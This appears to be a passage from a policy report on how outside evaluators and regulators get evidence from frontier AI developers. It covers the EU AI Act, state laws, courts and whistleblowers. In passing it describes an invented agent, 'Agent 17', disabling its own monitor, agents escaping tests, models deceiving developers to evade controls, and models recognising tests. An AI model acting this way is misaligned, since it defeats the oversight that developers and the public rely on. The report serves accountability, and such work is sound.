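| 7 | The developer refuses, citing customer data | Give only a vague reason, such as "security" | It must give her a specific reason and offer another way to answer the question |
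| 9 | It offers a version with customers' names hidden, in a secure room | Take weeks to vet her or find a laptop | Vetting and equipment are ready before the assessment starts |
| 10 | She finds that one cluster is missing and complains to the senior safety employee, then the board | Wait for the next board meeting | Each has five days to decide |
| 21 | The board upholds the refusal, and the log is due for routine deletion | Let the software delete it | The developer keeps anything she has requested until the dispute ends |
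| 25 | She sends the company her draft report | Redact the refusal as confidential | She may always publish the fact of a refusal and its effect on her conclusions |
| 30 | The report is due to appear | End the contract | Her right to publish survives termination |

The developer is most likely to stall on day 6. If it refuses, it has to give a reason that the board and eventually the public can judge, but while its lawyers are still considering the request, there is nothing to appeal or publish, and the assessment may end before they finish. The rule that silence counts as a refusal puts little burden on an honest company, which can always ask in writing for a few more days.

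With these terms in place, the report would appear on day 30. It would state that the developer had withheld the launch log for one cluster, so the evaluator could not confirm the developer's claim about monitoring. Readers would learn that nobody outside the company had been able to check whether an agent like Agent 17 had been at work there. The evaluator still wouldn't have the log. She could sue for breach of contract, but a small nonprofit that hopes to be invited back has good reasons not to.

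## What access to evidence does the law already require?

A regulator doesn't depend on a developer's invitation, so it can press for evidence without risking future access. European Union officials have had the power to demand evidence from frontier developers since August 2026. US states mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the federal government relies on a voluntary accord.

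### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with *systemic risk*. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The European Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to *Article 91* in its online edition of the Act. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Article 101*, a developer that refuses to provide information or access to its model, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum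 would be €600 million.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. On paper, this goes well beyond the access OpenAI gave its four assessors.

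The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' work. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions, but it leaves less evidence if an evaluator misuses her access.

Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert with reasons but has no veto. A strict reading of the contracts rule could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with OpenAI.

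The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. No evaluator working under the 2026 contracts has a comparable power.

The public may see little of what an evaluation finds, because the experts must keep sensitive information confidential and the regulation gives them no right to publish a report of their own.

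#### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

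On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

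That last problem is the hardest for a regulator to solve with fines, because a developer can answer every question honestly and still leave out an incident it never noticed or recorded.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can meet their duties under the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

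Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, signatories arrange for independent external evaluators to test a model before it goes on the market. The evaluators get "adequate" access, which may include the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning and a helpful-only version. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

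One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different risk. This exception is sensible for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough, and justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office. The exception may be necessary because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also let a developer avoid evaluation by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

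Signatories give evaluators more rights after release. An adequate number of evaluators get free access to the most capable public version and its least restricted counterpart, including the raw reasoning of both. If evaluators follow basic rules, signatories may not retaliate against them for what they publish. Signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, but they may delay it longer if publishing would materially increase the risk.

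The AI Office receives a report on each new model, normally by the day of release. Only national security law can justify redactions. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These examples give officials some raw evidence to compare with the developer's conclusions.

Signatories also report serious incidents. Once they learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten.

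Five years may be too short a time to keep incident records. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but steps in an investigation can restart that period, up to a total of ten years. A developer could therefore delete records that the Commission had not yet requested, even though the developer could still be fined over the incident.

### Do the EU rules reach internal use?

Kwon and Casper find that the AI Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. The main exemption they identify is for systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. But a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, also excludes models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

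Agent 17, from the invented log, was repairing code on a training cluster. Its developer could call that a purely internal process. A regulator could argue that the cluster trains the models the company sells, so the work is essential to a product. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them.

A similar dispute arose after agents escaped from tests in 2026. Some lawyers argued that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

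If the official is right, regulators can act after an agent escapes, when other companies may already hold evidence of what it did. The answer does not cover a model like Agent 17's, which staff use for everyday work and which may therefore be neither in testing nor on sale.

The Code's incident rules would not help much either. Agent 17 turned off its own monitor but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. Under the Code, this would probably count as a *near miss*, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. A developer may have to update its report on a model after a near miss, but the Code sets no separate deadline for reporting one.

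### What American states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that describes any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

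If a developer redacts a published document, it has to explain why as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Other laws could usefully copy this rule, because it preserves what the public cannot yet see. But it only requires the developer to keep its reports, not the logs behind them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the EU's fines.

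California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Its definition of such an incident suits internal agents better than the EU's does. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk is materially greater. What Agent 17 did that night could therefore be reportable even though no one was hurt. The developer would be the first to judge how much the risk had increased.

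New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Officials in both states must still take the quarterly summaries largely on trust.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The audit clause, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, has the developer "retain" the auditor, which suggests that the company will choose and pay its own auditor, as in finance. The law also requires each developer to publish its own framework, including how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If the framework includes little about internal agents, the auditor may have little to check them against.

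Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors, but neither had become law when that year's session ended. SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, much like the regulatory markets that Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Both bills could make auditors more trustworthy, but they would not by themselves require developers to give auditors access.

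### Washington: an accord and an unfinished bill

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary, although it leaves open the possibility of regulation later. A company that broke its commitment by refusing its auditor a log would therefore not be breaking the law.

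The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require independent audits and incident reports. The duties would increase with the developer's size, and a uniform national standard would replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the plan for independent audits in September.

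By December Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's authors, was rewriting it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The audits are probably the most important change for access to evidence, because they would bring some internal use of AI within the scope of federal law.

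The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, though its supporters can introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed that developers give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). But any law will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the scope and timing of new laws are uncertain because the two parties share power.

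### Going to court for the evidence

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer and ask for evidence through *discovery*, the exchange of documents before a trial. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, for example, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But those were customers' chats, not the logs of internal agents. Few claimants can also pay for years of litigation.

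Claimants also have to explain why they need the evidence, which is hard to do before seeing it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* calls this a "Catch-22", because the claimant needs access to justify the request, but the company does not have to give access until the claimant has justified it.

Whether a defendant gets access to source code can depend on luck, as two criminal cases about the software TrueAllele show. TrueAllele estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant access to its source code, partly because published articles and patents already described the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access. The defence there could point to a similar program, FST, whose code left out some of the data. This could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty,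 and the published description of FST's method did not mention it.

The New Jersey defendant benefited because someone had already examined comparable software. A person harmed by an internal AI agent would probably have no such examination to cite. The court also noted that TrueAllele's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. A claimant could make the same point about a developer that answered a request for logs with its own safety report.

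A claimant who wins access may still lack the expertise, computing power or infrastructure to use it. The paper suggests that courts accept substitutes for direct access. For example, a developer worried about theft could run the claimant's tests on its own servers instead of handing over the weights. This could work well if the claimant's expert can check that the developer ran the right model.

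Discovery also comes too late for some evidence. In a Canadian immigration case, officials had been deleting the relevant spreadsheets every day. If nobody is harmed, as on Agent 17's night, there may be no one with grounds to sue.

### Protection for staff who report

An employee may be able to alert regulators to a log that the regulators did not know existed. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

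The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained the training cluster and happened to see Agent 17's log might not qualify. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so an employee who told Apollo or METR instead of the attorney general would need some other legal protection. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's law as of January 2026.

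In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that gaps remained and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel with anonymous communication, deadlines for replies and clear rules on trade secrets. The Commission opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The Code mentions not retaliating against people who report to the authorities, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

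### How the laws compare

| Guarantee | EU AI Act and Code | State laws | Courts and whistleblowers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is made | Model reports, test results and incident records | Safety frameworks and incident reports; internal-use summaries in California and New York; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Neither can create a missing log | A complete, independent log of agent sessions |
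| Evidence is kept | Five years for incident records, ten for technical documentation | California: five years for the full text of redacted documents | A court can order preservation once a dispute begins | Copies of raw logs outside the developer |
| Outsiders can reach it | The AI Office can demand information and deep access to models | Officials receive reports and summaries; Illinois auditors check compliance | Claimants must justify requests; staff can tip off officials | Models that are used internally but never released |
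| Outsiders can report it | Evaluators of released models can publish, usually within 30 business days | The public sees frameworks and redacted reports | Courts may seal evidence; the law protects reports mainly to officials | A right to publish findings about internal systems |

#### Nobody else has to hold a copy

None of these rules requires a developer to send raw logs to an outside custodian as its systems create them. Regulators mostly receive reports the developer has written, while the logs stay on its servers. The AI Office can demand more evidence, but by then the developer may have deleted evidence it had no duty to keep.

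The EU's July regulation lets the Commission decide how, and for how long, developers will share information with it in real or nearly real time. This provision covers how data is sent and does not require developers to send agent logs. However, the Commission could use the same kind of connection to receive hourly fingerprints of those logs if it could show that it needed them to check compliance.

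### Should the law go further now?

The case for a statute is strongest where developers have the most to hide, because a company can leave a voluntary arrangement, decline to sign a code or narrow an evaluator's access. Companies did most of these things in 2026. Waiting is also risky. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

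The opposing argument is that legislators would be writing today's immature methods into law. The EU has already had some trouble of this kind with its training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have the strictest duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could soon exceed the threshold. An outdated audit rule could do more damage. If it required tests that models had learned to recognise, companies would pay for them every year and the public would be falsely reassured.

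This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but a weak reason to let developers decide on access. The EU separates test methods from access fairly well. The Act creates the power to demand access, the July regulation lists what that access can include, and the Code describes how to test. The Code's drafters recommend updating it regularly, perhaps every two years. Even that may be too slow, since the Code was less than a year old when METR did the first embedded assessment.

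Flexible terms such as "adequate access" also leave more to the regulator, and they have little effect unless officials know what to ask for and can recognise a poor answer. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that European pay and hiring procedures made it hard to recruit experts.

Some duties would stay useful longer than a list of tests. Whatever methods evaluators use in five years, they will need preserved logs, copies that the developer can't delete, and staff who can speak without losing their jobs. A legislature could require these now. Deciding which internal systems the rules cover is harder, but if legislators leave that open, each developer will decide for itself.

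If the US Congress passed a weak audit rule that replaced state laws, Illinois could not require more, even if auditors later developed better methods. Trahan's version of a federal law would set a minimum and let states go beyond it. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, but a mistake in one would be easier to correct.
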